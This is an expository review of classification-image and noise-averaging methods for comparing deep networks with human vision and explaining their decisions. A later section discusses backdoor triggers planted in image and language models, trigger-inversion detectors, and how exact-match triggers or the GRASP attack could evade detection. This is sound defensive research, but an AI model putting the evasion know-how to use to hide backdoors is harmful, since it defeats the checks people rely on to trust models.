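Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, tested AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, on the fat/thin task. They replaced its last layer with a single unit that classified shapes as "fat" or "thin", and trained only the weights leading to that unit. All 22,000 training images had the sides drawn in, so training could favor features between the discs. The network then misclassified only 2.7% of new images of the same kind.

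For the classification images, Baker and colleagues used 100,000 noisy images with drawn sides and 100,000 without, and set the contrast so that the network was right about 75% of the time. Noise at the discs influenced the network in both conditions, but noise along the sides did so only when the sides were drawn. The network could therefore match people's accuracy on the Kanizsa squares without using the space between the discs.

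Baker and colleagues first had to deal with a response bias. In a preliminary experiment with wire frames, the network called thin shapes fat much more often than it called fat shapes thin, because the decision unit adds a constant to its input. With such a bias, one of the four averages comes from few trials and is noisy. They therefore correlated the noise at each pixel with the unit's activity, leaving out the constant. The constant moves the criterion but does not affect how the activity varies with the noise, so the correlation is the same for any bias.

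Unlike a label, the activity also shows how close each decision was. For a linear classifier that is right on 75% of trials, the four averages need nearly twice as many trials as the activity map to reach the same precision, if the experimenter first subtracts the mean activity for each signal. Human observers give only labels, so the published comparison is between the network's activity map and label-based human images. This difference in method probably mattered little, because the network's own label-based images looked much like its activity maps, only slightly fainter.

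The two maps also show that the network was not linear. Baker and colleagues tested the network with the same weights in both conditions, so a linear classifier would have given the same image twice. Instead, the space between the discs stopped influencing the network's responses when the lines were removed. One possible explanation is that units responding to the sides are active only when a line is present, so weak noise alone does not affect them. In people, the space between the discs influences responses even without the lines.

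A faint influence could still have gone undetected, because Baker and colleagues judged the result from smoothed maps and gave no upper limit for the weight between the discs. An influence as strong as the human one would probably have been visible, since the network completed ten times as many trials in each condition as each person and had no internal noise.

Baker and colleagues mention two further limits. The method assumes a linear classifier, although their first analyses without that assumption gave similar results. People also had only half a second to look, and with unlimited time they might have judged the discs one by one. Baker and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the illusory contours are so strong and judging single discs takes more effort.

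### Whether networks complete shapes

Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, call the title of Baker and colleagues' paper too strong. They argue that a classification image shows which parts of the input affect the answer, while shape completion should appear in the network's internal responses. Experimenters can read internal responses directly in a network but have to infer them in people.

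Their test used three kinds of picture: a whole triangle, the same triangle with the middle of each side missing, and three corners turned so that they no longer line up. They measured

closure = similarity(aligned corners, whole triangle) − similarity(disordered corners, whole triangle)

where similarity is the cosine between the responses of a hidden layer to the two pictures. The whole triangle always had a different position and rotation from the fragments, so overlapping pixels could not produce the effect. In Inception, a convolutional network trained on photographs, closure was positive and increased with the length of the remaining sides. It was zero in a copy trained on white noise, and weak but not zero in an untrained copy.

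This is consistent with Baker and colleagues' result. A hidden unit could respond to three corners that point towards each other and ignore everything between them. The network would then treat the corners as a triangle, but the gaps would be blank in its classification image. Kim and colleagues accept that their network would probably not reproduce the human classification images.

People can show the same combination. In *Perceptually interpolated contours in shape discrimination*, Murray, Gold and colleagues (2001) used four L-shaped corners that people group into a square without seeing illusory contours. The observers' classification images showed that they did not use whole sides of the square. Kim and colleagues' triangle fragments are more like these corners than Kanizsa discs, so even a network that processed the fragments as people do might give a classification image with blank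 gaps.

Other studies measure the network's answers. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) tested shape-classifying networks on Kanizsa figures. Feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction only, gave "square" a probability close to zero. Networks with feedback from later layers to earlier ones gave it a probability of nearly 0.5. This fits Baker and colleagues' suggestion that feedback might help a network fill in the gaps. But a network could also answer "square" from the discs alone, so the test does not show that the space between them mattered. Repeating the fat/thin experiment on the networks with feedback would test that directly.

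In *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues retrained the last layer of nine networks to name polygons with 3 to 12 sides, then removed the middle of each side. Accuracy fell sharply when only 10% of each side was missing, although most networks stayed above chance until 20% to 30% was missing. They conclude that the networks do not show closure.

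This is a stricter criterion than Kim and colleagues', and the two sets of results do not clearly conflict. Kim and colleagues' measure also fell as more of each side disappeared, which could make an incomplete polygon harder to name. Zhang and colleagues did not compare aligned fragments with disordered ones, so their experiment does not show whether alignment helped. They also did not test people, who might have trouble telling an incomplete 11-sided polygon from a 12-sided one. Two of the nine networks correctly named at most about half of the complete polygons.

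Recent papers still disagree about whether networks perceive illusory contours. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (2025) concludes that most current networks essentially cannot perceive the contours that people see where two offset sets of parallel lines meet. Kobayashi and Nishida (2026), in *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks*, reach the opposite conclusion about illusory shapes. They adjusted an image until a network's internal responses to it matched its responses to an illusory figure, while constraining the pixels where the inducing elements were. Illusory shapes appeared in the images reconstructed from early layers of several trained networks, but not with untrained networks or control figures.

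Kim and colleagues found the weakest closure in the shallower layers they tested, but this may not conflict with the shapes in early layers. Their measure compares triangles at different positions and rotations, and a unit that responds to only a small area cannot respond to the same triangle elsewhere. A reconstruction preserves position, so it can reveal a local effect that the closure measure misses. Kobayashi and Nishida's poster abstract gives no figures for how strong the shapes were. A shape in a reconstruction also need not affect the network's final answer.

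Most of these results can therefore be true together. Trained networks may respond to aligned fragments as parts of a whole, and some early layers may respond as if a faint shape were present, while AlexNet's fat/thin answers do not depend on the pixels between the discs. The dispute is partly about which of these findings should count as perception. Baker and colleagues found that people and one network behaved differently, and evidence about hidden layers does not overturn that finding.

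### Judging whether a face is male or female

Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, found much closer agreement. They used VGG-Face, a convolutional network trained to identify individual people, and retrained its last layer to label faces male or female. The retrained network labeled 98.6% of test faces correctly.

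Song and colleagues added noise to a blend of the average male face and the average female face. They built the noise from 4,092 gratings with random contrasts, a method Mangini and Biederman introduced. VGG-Face labelled 20,000 noisy faces, and sixteen students labelled 1,000 each. The network's classification image had a correlation of 0.73 with the one from the pooled human data.

Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with AlexNet, which had learned to recognise objects rather than individual people. After retraining, it classified 89.3% of test faces correctly, but its classification image had a correlation of −0.04 with the human one. They also compared the classification images at each spatial frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles across the image. Low frequencies show broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies show fine detail. The last column of the table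 gives the approximate standard deviation of the correlation between two unrelated templates, calculated from the number of contrasts.

| Cycles per image | Number of contrasts | VGG-Face and people | AlexNet and people | Spread expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 192 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 768 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
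| 32 | 3,072 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

VGG-Face's template matched people's closely at the two lowest frequencies and weakly at the others. The overall correlation of 0.73 depends heavily on those two frequencies. They account for only 60 of the 4,092 contrasts, but each of the 60 covers a large part of the image and so affects many pixels.

The weak correlations at high frequencies are several times larger than chance would produce. At 8 cycles per image, AlexNet agreed with people exactly as well as VGG-Face did. The table supports Song and colleagues' description of AlexNet's information as completely different from that of people, but only for coarse patterns.

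### Sampling error in the human image

Song and colleagues report correlations in their main text without correcting for sampling error in the human image. They conclude that people and VGG-Face share a representation mainly at low frequencies. But sampling error alone could produce the low correlations at high frequencies, so these are weak evidence of a difference.

If the true weights at one frequency are typically half as large as their standard errors in both the human and network images, the expected correlation between the images is only 0.20, even if the underlying templates are identical. If the weights are typically five times their standard errors, the expected correlation is 0.96. Weights of half a standard error are also nearly impossible to detect individually. In the human data, only 12 of the 4,092 contrasts had a significant effect, and nine of those were at the two lowest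 frequencies. VGG-Face had 104 significant contrasts, none at 32 cycles per image.

The human data are public, so anyone could estimate the correction. One way is to split the human trials randomly in half, make a classification image from each half and correlate the two images at every frequency. If this correlation is h, the reliability of the full human image is 2h/(1 + h). Dividing the correlation between person and network by the square root of this reliability removes the effect of human sampling error. For example, if h were 0.05 at the highest frequency, a correlation of 0.11 with an error-free network image would become 0.36. The network's sampling error is easier to reduce. Having the network label a million noisy faces instead of 20,000 would nearly eliminate it.

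The correction could raise the high-frequency correlations a lot or hardly at all, depending on h. It would matter less at the two lowest frequencies, where the correlations are already high.

### What AlexNet's face template describes

Song and colleagues also used each classification image as a template for 26,902 real faces, scoring each face by multiplying it by the image and adding up the products. The male and female scores were 1.62 standard deviations apart for VGG-Face's image, 1.58 for the human image and 0.30 for a scrambled image. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the VGG-Face and human templates would each sort about 79% of the faces correctly.

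The distance for AlexNet's image was −0.35, with the sexes in the wrong order. This template would label only about 43% of real faces correctly, although AlexNet was right on 89.3% of test faces. So the image cannot describe well how AlexNet judges real faces. It describes AlexNet's answers to one blended face covered in noise, and the network may use different features for that face than for real ones.

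The choice of base image may have contributed. Song and colleagues picked a blend that was nearly neutral for VGG-Face, but AlexNet labelled most of the noisy versions male. They therefore counted a face as male for AlexNet only if it activated the "male" unit more than the average noisy face did. This produced enough of both labels, but the resulting classification image describes a boundary that AlexNet doesn't normally use. A blend chosen to be neutral for AlexNet would have made the comparison fairer.

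Song and colleagues conclude that a network needs experience of identifying individual faces to acquire a human-like template. They support this with VGG-16, which has the same architecture as VGG-Face but was trained to recognise objects, and which also gave an image unlike the human one. This makes architecture an unlikely explanation. However, VGG-Face was also trained on more than two million photographs of faces, so the result could come from the photographs instead of the task. Training a network on the same photographs for a different task, such as judging age, would help to separate the two.

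### Comparing more than the first-order image

Two classifiers can have classification images of the same shape and still follow different rules. Suppose one classifier answers A when the sum of three pixels is positive, and another answers A when at least two of the three are positive. With white noise and a blank base image, both classification images weight the three pixels equally, but the classifiers disagree on 16% of noise fields. For the pixel values (2, −0.5, −0.5), the sum is positive but only one pixel is, so the first classifier answers A and the second answers B. An experimenter who gives a person and a network the same noise fields can look for such disagreements trial by trial, as well as compare the classification images.

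Neri (2022), in *Deep networks may capture biological behavior*, tested how far convolutional networks resemble people on a simple task, detecting and discriminating bars at different contrasts. He gave the networks the same stimuli as human observers and described both at several levels of detail, from the percentage of correct answers to the tuning of the underlying mechanism (which stimuli it responds to and how strongly).

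Some networks showed human-like trends in the simple measures, depending on their architecture and training, but the detailed measures showed large differences. In general, popular networks did not reproduce the characteristic properties of human bar detection.

Neri then trained networks to imitate a circuit designed to stand in for a human observer, using its responses to unstructured input. The networks could learn the detailed human-like properties this way, so they can represent the human process, but the usual training does not lead them to it. A match in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network shares the human process. A match between classification images is stronger evidence, but it still leaves out nonlinear effects such as the gain control that Neri's earlier work found in people.

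### Familiar faces and new viewpoints

Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, compared templates made of facial features instead of pixels. Their generative model builds a realistic face from separate numbers for its three-dimensional shape and its surface texture. Fourteen people compared random faces from the model with their memory of four people they worked with. In each of 1,800 trials per colleague, they chose the most similar of six faces and rated its similarity from 1 to 6.

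Daube and colleagues trained five networks on about three million faces from the same model. The networks shared a basic architecture but had different goals, such as naming the person or reconstructing the picture. For each participant, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's internal responses to predict the participant's ratings. They then had the fitted model choose and rate faces, and computed a template from its ratings as they had from the person's. Each template consisted of the slopes relating the ratings to every feature of the face.

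The network with the most human-like templates had learned to reconstruct a frontal view of a face from a picture taken at any angle. Both its predictions and people's ratings depended on the shape of the face, and texture did not predict the ratings.

Daube and colleagues fitted the final step to each person's ratings, so their network had more help than Baker's or Song's. A good match shows that the network's responses contain the features the person uses, but not that the network would use them without the fitting. Attempts to predict the ratings without it failed. They fitted each person separately because people differed consistently, and the models predicted a person's answers better than other participants' ratings did. Gold and colleagues' observers also differed. One used both vertical sides of the square, and the other two used mainly the left. Pooling people's data into one image,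 as Song and colleagues did, can hide such differences.

A much simpler model nearly matched the best networks at first. It used principal component analysis to reduce each picture to 512 numbers and predicted the ratings from those. Daube and colleagues then tested all the models on faces turned by 30 degrees, aged to 80 years or changed to the opposite sex, and compared the results with 12 new people's answers. The simple model did poorly when the viewpoint changed, but did slightly better than the best network on aged faces. An experimenter who used only frontal faces might have concluded that people need only a weighted sum of simple picture components, because templates that agree on one set of stimuli can lead to different answers on another.

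### Human templates in a machine classifier

A human template can also be used as part of a computer vision system. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* estimated people's templates in the feature spaces that such systems use, one of which was the output of the last convolutional layer of a network trained on ImageNet.

The procedure had four steps:

1. The experimenters drew 150,000 random points in the feature space from white Gaussian noise.
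2. A program that inverts features turned each point into a picture. The noise was white among the features but produced smooth blobs and edges in the picture.
3. Online workers marked the pictures in which they saw a given object, such as a car. At ten cents per 100 pictures, one answer to every picture cost about $150.
4. The experimenters averaged the feature vectors of the pictures marked "car" and subtracted the average of the rest.

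The noise is white in the feature space, so this difference estimates a linear observer's weights on the features with no need to correct for correlations. Converted back into an image, the average for cars shows a blurred vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky.

The result is a direction c in the same space as the weights w of a machine classifier, so the two can be compared or combined directly. The experimenters trained a support vector machine with the added condition that w must stay within a set angle of c:

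w·c / (|w||c|) ≥ cos(angle)

They used an angle of 30 degrees. This is a strong restriction, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. The condition restricts the direction of w but not its length.

The table gives average precision on a standard collection of photographs. This score measures how well a classifier ranks photographs that contain the object above those that don't, and 100 is perfect. "Example" means a training photograph that contains the object. The classifiers trained on examples were also trained on the full set of photographs without the object.

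| Classifier | Car | Television | Person | Bottle | Fire hydrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 7.3 | 2.6 | 32.3 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Human template alone | 27.5 | 23.8 | 65.6 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One example | 11.6 | 38.6 | 55.2 | 11.2 | 1.7 |
| One example and human template | 29.0 | 43.1 | 69.3 | 11.7 | 7.0 |
| Five examples | 37.8 | 66.7 | 70.1 | 38.1 | 50.1 |
| Five examples and human template | 43.5 | 68.8 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 50.1 |

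The human template alone scored well above chance for every object except the bottle, although the workers had seen only noise. With a single photograph of a car, adding the template raised the score from 11.6 to 29.0, but the template alone scored 27.5. The result for televisions is more informative because one photograph scored higher than the template, and the two combined scored higher than either, so the template must have contained useful information that the photograph lacked. With five examples, adding the template raised the score by at most 5.7 points.

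The template also helped when the training and test photographs came from different collections. It sometimes added more than five points for a classifier trained on cars from one collection and tested on another. This fits the idea that the human template lacks the biases of any one collection, such as always showing cars from the side. The template still depends on photographs, because the network had learned its features from ImageNet. Fire hydrants are a partial exception, since they were not a category in that training.

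The experimenters also compared workers in India and the United States who looked for sports balls in the same kind of noise. The averaged noise looked red for the Indian workers and orange or brown for the Americans. The experimenters suggest that the Indian workers imagined cricket balls and the Americans imagined basketballs or American footballs. This is plausible, but two averages of noise always differ somewhat, so the claim needs a permutation test that shuffles the workers between the two groups.

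### Testing a network's explanations on people

In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) argue that classification images and Bubbles can be slow and noisy, and that the results are hard to compare with a network's outputs. They replace the human classification image with a test based on an attribution map, which scores how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. They hide all but the highest-scoring pixels and measure how well people recognise the image from what is left. If people find the same images easy or hard in this form as they do when they see them whole, the map may point to information that people use too.

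Accuracy alone would also be misleading here. People saw a picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it showed. They were right 93% of the time when the picture contained the object without its background, and 83% of the time with Bubbles masks that showed 80% of the pixels. But the Bubbles pictures better predicted which original images people found difficult, with a consistency of 0.56 against 0.38.

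The Bubbles benchmark took about 36,000 human trials for 40 images, plus about 10,000 more to test the resulting masks. Muzellec and colleagues report that masks from the best combination of network and attribution method predicted human behaviour as well as the Bubbles masks did, with far fewer trials. Their method needs fewer trials because the candidate regions come from the network and people only test them. It can therefore miss a feature that people use if no network's map contains it, whereas noise over the whole image could reveal that feature.

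Like a Bubbles map, such a mask does not show whether light or dark pixels favour an answer. Muzellec and colleagues compared 11 networks and 12 attribution methods, and the maps differed far more between methods applied to the same network than between separately trained copies of that network.

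## Finding planted features, and the comparison with gradient explanations

A map of the features a network uses is hard to check because usually nobody knows what those features are. An experimenter can avoid this problem by training a network on images in which a small artificial mark predicts the label. If the network learns to rely on the mark, an accurate map should show it.

### Patches planted in training images

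Borji and Lin ran this test three times. They first added an x-shaped patch of 3 by 3 pixels to the top left corner of half of the 0s in the MNIST training set and relabelled those images as 1s. For another network, they added a c-shaped patch to the top right corner of half of the 8s and relabelled them as 9s. For a CIFAR-10 network, they added an H-shaped patch to half of the birds and relabelled them as cats.

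The networks performed normally on clean test images, but when Borji and Lin put the patch on every 0 in the test set, the first network labelled the 0s as 1s. Security researchers call a hidden rule like this a backdoor or trojan, and the patch that activates it a trigger.

Borji and Lin then averaged the noise by label, as they had for the unpatched networks. The digit averages looked much as before, but with a strong new spot where the patch had been. The CIFAR-10 averages also showed the patch.

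For comparison, they computed the gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong the network's answer is) for each training image and averaged the gradients into a map. The map had only a faint mark at the patch. Brightening those pixels increased the loss for 8s and reduced it for images labelled 9, as the planted rule predicts.

Averaging gradients of the loss may have put the gradient method at a disadvantage. In a network with two labels and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss is, apart from its sign, 1 − p times the gradient of the score, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If p is 99.9%, the image contributes only a thousandth of its score gradient. These networks were nearly always right, and if they were also confident, most training images added almost nothing to the average. Averaging gradients of the score might have shown the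 patch more clearly.

### Patches that noise could miss

Three successes in three tests are not enough to establish a detection rate. A method that found only 37% of patches would succeed three times in a row in one experiment out of twenty. Borji and Lin also judged the maps by eye while knowing where each patch was. They give no false-alarm rate, which would require maps from many clean networks and a fixed rule for what counts as a patch.

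The patches were also easy to find. Each had a fixed position, and MNIST has about 5,900 0s and 6,700 1s, so roughly 30% of the training images labelled 1 had the patch. Anyone with access to the training data could have seen it by averaging those images.

Finding a patch with a weaker influence mainly requires more noise fields. For a linear classifier that uses two labels equally often, a pixel's expected z-score is 0.798√(fn), where f is the pixel's share of the template's squared length and n is the number of noise fields. If each pixel in the patch has a share of 0.02%, the expected z-score per pixel is 1.1 after 10,000 noise fields, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 11 after a million.

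A patch whose position varies is harder to find. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 676 possible positions in an MNIST image. If the network responded to it at any of them, the classification image would spread its effect over the whole picture and might show no spot.

An attacker can also train the network to respond only to the exact patch. Suppose the backdoor requires five particular pixels to be at least two standard deviations brighter than average. White noise meets this condition about once in 160 million images, so a million noise fields would almost certainly not activate the backdoor. Borji and Lin's averages showed the patches, so their networks must have responded to partial matches.

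### How current detectors look for triggers

Recent detectors mostly examine the network's weights or use its gradients to search for a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a research programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The programme's teams built detectors that inspect a finished model, because an organisation that obtains a model from someone else often cannot inspect the training data.

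Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights. It is fast, but it becomes much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion is slower and tries to reconstruct the trigger:

1. Choose a possible target label and add a candidate pattern to several clean images.
2. Use gradients to change the pattern so that more of the images receive the target label, while keeping the pattern small.
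3. Repeat for other labels, and treat the model as suspicious if an unusually small pattern works for one of them.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach. They report its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, for which guessing gives 0.5. Across five rounds of tests on image classifiers, the best AUC in each round was between 0.86 and 0.93, although one team's method scored only 0.61 in one round.

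Many false alarms come from natural triggers, which are ordinary features that a clean model relies on too heavily. If a network has learned to associate grass with cows, adding grass to a picture may make it output "cow". One tool, Ex-Ray, compares a suspected trigger with the normal differences between the two classes and rejects the trigger if it largely matches them. This improved the accuracy of existing detectors by 2% to 41%. A classification image could produce the same false alarms, because it would show a strong natural feature in the same way as a planted one.

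The programme's tests were much larger than Borji and Lin's. ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion method for systems that locate objects in pictures, correctly identified whether a model had a backdoor for 94% of 594 models, 304 of them clean. Methods adapted from image classification averaged 61%. Trigger inversion is still limited by its assumption that the trigger is small and consistent. Researchers in the programme also developed an attack called GRASP that evaded gradient-based detection without weakening the backdoor.

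Newer detectors apply similar ideas to other models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested trigger inversion on 50 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method classified 47 correctly and had an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.687 and 0.495 for two older methods. However, 40 of the 50 models had backdoors, so calling every model backdoored would have been right 80% of the time. The ten clean models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well.

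For language models, *CSO-LLM* (2026) found that several older methods could sometimes recover the one-token trigger "mb" but did much worse than its own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

A detector's false-alarm rate can also depend on how the clean models were trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a weight-based detector that wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a lower learning rate than the models used to set the threshold. After the researchers rescaled the weight changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. But zero false alarms in six models is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. A proper test of classification images would likewise need many clean networks, trained in different ways.

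Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) used a method closer to the classification-image test in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*. They added increasing amounts of noise to images and plotted how the network responded. Networks with backdoors were more sensitive to noise, and the curves revealed the target label. An investigator could use such curves to find a suspicious label, then compute its classification image to look for the patch.

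A classifier trained on gradient maps can also detect trojans. A Boston University team in the TrojAI programme trained one on maps from clean and trojaned models. For models that detect malicious PDF files, it reached an AUC of up to 0.99. Unlike a classification image, this method needs the model's gradients and a collection of models already known to be clean or trojaned.

### Changing a label with the average noise

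Adding a recovered pattern to new images tests whether it influences the network's answers. When Borji and Lin mixed digits with the average noise for a chosen label, with the noise making up 80% of the mix, the network gave that label 21% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The 10% chance level accounts for patterns that disrupt the network without favouring the target label. If an experimenter mixed the same arbitrary pattern into a digit ten times, naming a different target label each time, the network would give the same answer every time and match the target once. A result of 21% therefore shows that the averages contain information specific to their labels.

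But the effect is weak. Even when the average made up 70% of the mixture, leaving the digit less than a third of its original contrast, the network gave the chosen label only 12.3% of the time. Borji and Lin present the averages as a way to attack a network using only its labels, but an attacker would have to make the digit very faint to succeed often.

They had more success inside the CIFAR-10 network. They averaged the responses of its sixth convolutional layer to noise labelled "car" and mixed this average into the layer's response to a picture of a frog. The network then classified the picture as "car". This method worked well for labels such as "cat" and "bird", but less well for others, such as "horse". It requires access to the network's internal responses. It also bypasses the earlier layers, so it does not show that the corresponding pixel pattern would change the classification.

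A more direct test on the patched networks would be to copy the bright spot from the classification image for 1 onto clean 0s and count how many the network then labels 1. Borji and Lin report this kind of test only for the original patch. Testing the bright spot would show whether the classification image contains enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor.

### Other ways to explain a network

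Most other methods explain the network's answer to one image. A **plain gradient map** shows, for each pixel, how much a label's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. After the network computes the score, a single calculation backwards through its layers gives these values for every pixel.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes two problems with these maps. An important feature can have a slope near zero because the score has levelled off and no longer responds to small changes in that feature. The slopes can also vary sharply between images that look identical to people, which makes the map noisy.

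**SmoothGrad**, the method Smilkov and colleagues propose, adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each and averages the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked best for the photographs, and using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct maps for comparison, and a map that looks cleaner isn't necessarily a more accurate account of the network.

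**LIME** requires only the network's outputs. For a photograph, it usually works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into segments of similar colour and texture.
2. Hide random combinations of segments and record the score for the label each time.
3. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the score from which segments are visible, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original.

The fitted weights show which segments support the label. LIME needs far fewer queries than a classification image of the same picture, because it estimates weights for perhaps 50 segments instead of 150,528 pixel values. But it cannot show differences within a segment.

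RISE multiplies the picture by thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the score the network gives the label for the masked picture. It resembles Bubbles, but uses scores for a single picture instead of correct and incorrect answers for many. The masks hide regions by turning them black, so hiding a black ball on a white background does not change it, and RISE can miss the ball even if the network relies on it.

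**Activation maximisation** creates an image for a label instead of explaining an existing one. It starts with a random image and repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the label's score. Trigger inversion similarly optimises a small pattern, which has to raise the label's score when added to many different images.

A classification image on a grey base image shows the direction of one step of this kind, using the smoothed label probability in place of the score. For a linear classifier, later steps would follow the same direction, so both methods would reveal the template. For a deep network, many steps can lead to an image that looks like meaningless noise to people but that the network labels with high confidence. Penalties can make the result look more natural, but they also impose an assumption about which images the network scores highly.

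### From the gradient identity to SmoothGrad

The gradient identity connects SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, to the classification image, which averages noise. Let S(x) be the network's score for a label, b the base image, and n white Gaussian noise with variance σ².

1. The proof of the gradient identity differentiates only the bell curve of the noise, so it still works if the score replaces the label probability. It then gives: average of n · S(b + n) = σ² · ∇(average of S(b + n)).
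2. If the score has no jumps, the slope of the average score equals the average of the slopes. The right-hand side is therefore σ² times the average of ∇S(b + n).
3. That average is the SmoothGrad map for image b. Multiplying each noise field by its score, averaging the products and dividing by σ² therefore gives the same map without using gradients.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove a more general result. They also study a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear model to the outputs, without hiding segments or weighting the copies. With enough samples, SmoothGrad and this version of LIME both converge to

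Σ⁻¹ × covariance(input, output)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If the output is a label coded as 1 or 0, this formula gives the classification image corrected for correlated noise, apart from its scale. This version of LIME, applied to hard labels, is therefore a classification-image experiment.

The equality with SmoothGrad fails for hard labels. Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, but step 2 does not work for a function that jumps. With a base value of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the covariance formula gives 0.399 for the earlier one-pixel classifier, which labels the input A whenever the pixel is above 0. SmoothGrad gives zero because the gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where a random copy almost never lands.

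### Where the two maps differ

Researchers apply SmoothGrad to scores, which avoids the blank map but can change the pixels' relative weights. In the earlier example, a classifier answered A when x₁ + x₂³ was positive. If that sum is the score and the base image is zero at both pixels, SmoothGrad and the classification image give the second pixel different weights relative to the first.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Second pixel ÷ first pixel, classification image | Second pixel ÷ first pixel, SmoothGrad |
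|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 12 |

The maps agree when the noise is weak. When the noise is strong, x₂³ sometimes makes the score very large, and SmoothGrad reflects the full size of that change. The classification image is computed from the labels, which show only whether the score is positive, so a score of 20 counts the same as a score of 1. It therefore describes how often the answer changes, which SmoothGrad does not.

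The base image also matters. SmoothGrad usually starts from a photograph, while a classification image often starts from a blank or neutral image. The two methods can therefore give different results for a nonlinear network even if both use scores. An experimenter could compute a classification image around a photograph, but the noise might rarely change the label. If the photograph is three standard deviations from the boundary, only about one noisy copy in 740 gets a different label. SmoothGrad with 50 copies would still average 50 gradients.

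Adding noise to a photograph can also produce impossible pixel values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that this problem causes about 12.6% of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad maps. Gaussian noise makes a black pixel darker than black in half of the noisy copies. If the noise has a standard deviation of 15% of the valid range, a mid-grey pixel leaves that range in fewer than one copy in 1,000. A grey base image therefore largely avoids the problem at moderate noise levels. Clipping the impossible values instead makes the noise non-Gaussian, so the identity holds only approximately.

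SmoothGrad can keep features that a classification image for a whole label would cancel. Smilkov and colleagues found that ignoring the sign of each slope made maps of photographs clearer, since a ball may be darker or lighter than its background. They could ignore the sign because each map describes a single picture. In a classification image around a neutral base, the light and dark versions may cancel during averaging, and taking absolute values afterwards cannot restore them.

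Gradients also give much more information per query. For a linear score, a single gradient is the exact template, while a classification image for full-size colour pictures needs about a million labels to come close to it. Agarwal and colleagues derive upper limits on the number of samples that SmoothGrad and their version of LIME need. Other things being equal, going from 784 input values to 150,528 raises the limit about 1.5-fold for SmoothGrad and about 300-fold for LIME. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these limits, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

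Reducing the number of input dimensions makes noise averaging more practical. Thoret and colleagues used principal components to describe the sounds in their sleep study and needed only 9,800 to 20,000 noise samples per classifier. The table compares the methods in their usual form.

| Method | Access needed | Typical number of queries | Result describes | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification image | Labels | 10,000 to 1 million | A label, near the base image | Features that move or change sign blur or cancel; some labels never occur |
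| Plain gradient map | Gradients | 1 | One image | Noisy; misses features when the score has levelled off |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | About 50 | One image | Depends on the noise level; noise can leave the valid pixel range |
| LIME | Scores | About 1,000 | One image | Depends on the segments; can change greatly after a small change to the image |
| RISE | Scores | Several thousand | One image | Misses black features; does not show whether light or dark pixels matter |
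| Activation maximisation | Gradients | Hundreds of steps | A label | Depends on the starting image and penalties; may look like noise |

### Published comparisons

Before testing masked images on people, Muzellec and colleagues used networks to compare the explanation methods. They masked images with one network's map, ran that network and a second one on the masked images, and correlated the two networks' accuracies image by image. A high correlation suggests that the map marks features both networks use.

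SmoothGrad did best of the 12 methods, with an average correlation of 0.73, and deconvolution, another gradient-based method, did worst, with 0.66. Plain gradient maps came seventh, so smoothing raised them six places. But maps that multiply each gradient by the pixel's value fell from second to fourth when smoothed. The best and worst averages differ by only 0.07, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

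People chose the correct object 84% of the time when SmoothGrad masks left only 5% of a picture's pixels visible. Guessing would have given 50%. This shows that the selected pixels were useful, although a person and a network could use them in different ways.

The evidence that SmoothGrad predicts human behaviour better than deconvolution is less clear. Muzellec and colleagues compared a network's accuracy on the masked images with people's accuracy on the originals. They report a significant advantage for SmoothGrad (t(5) = 1.888, p = 0.009), but that t value corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.06. The same comparison with two monkeys gives stronger support (t(5) = 2.79, p = 0.019).

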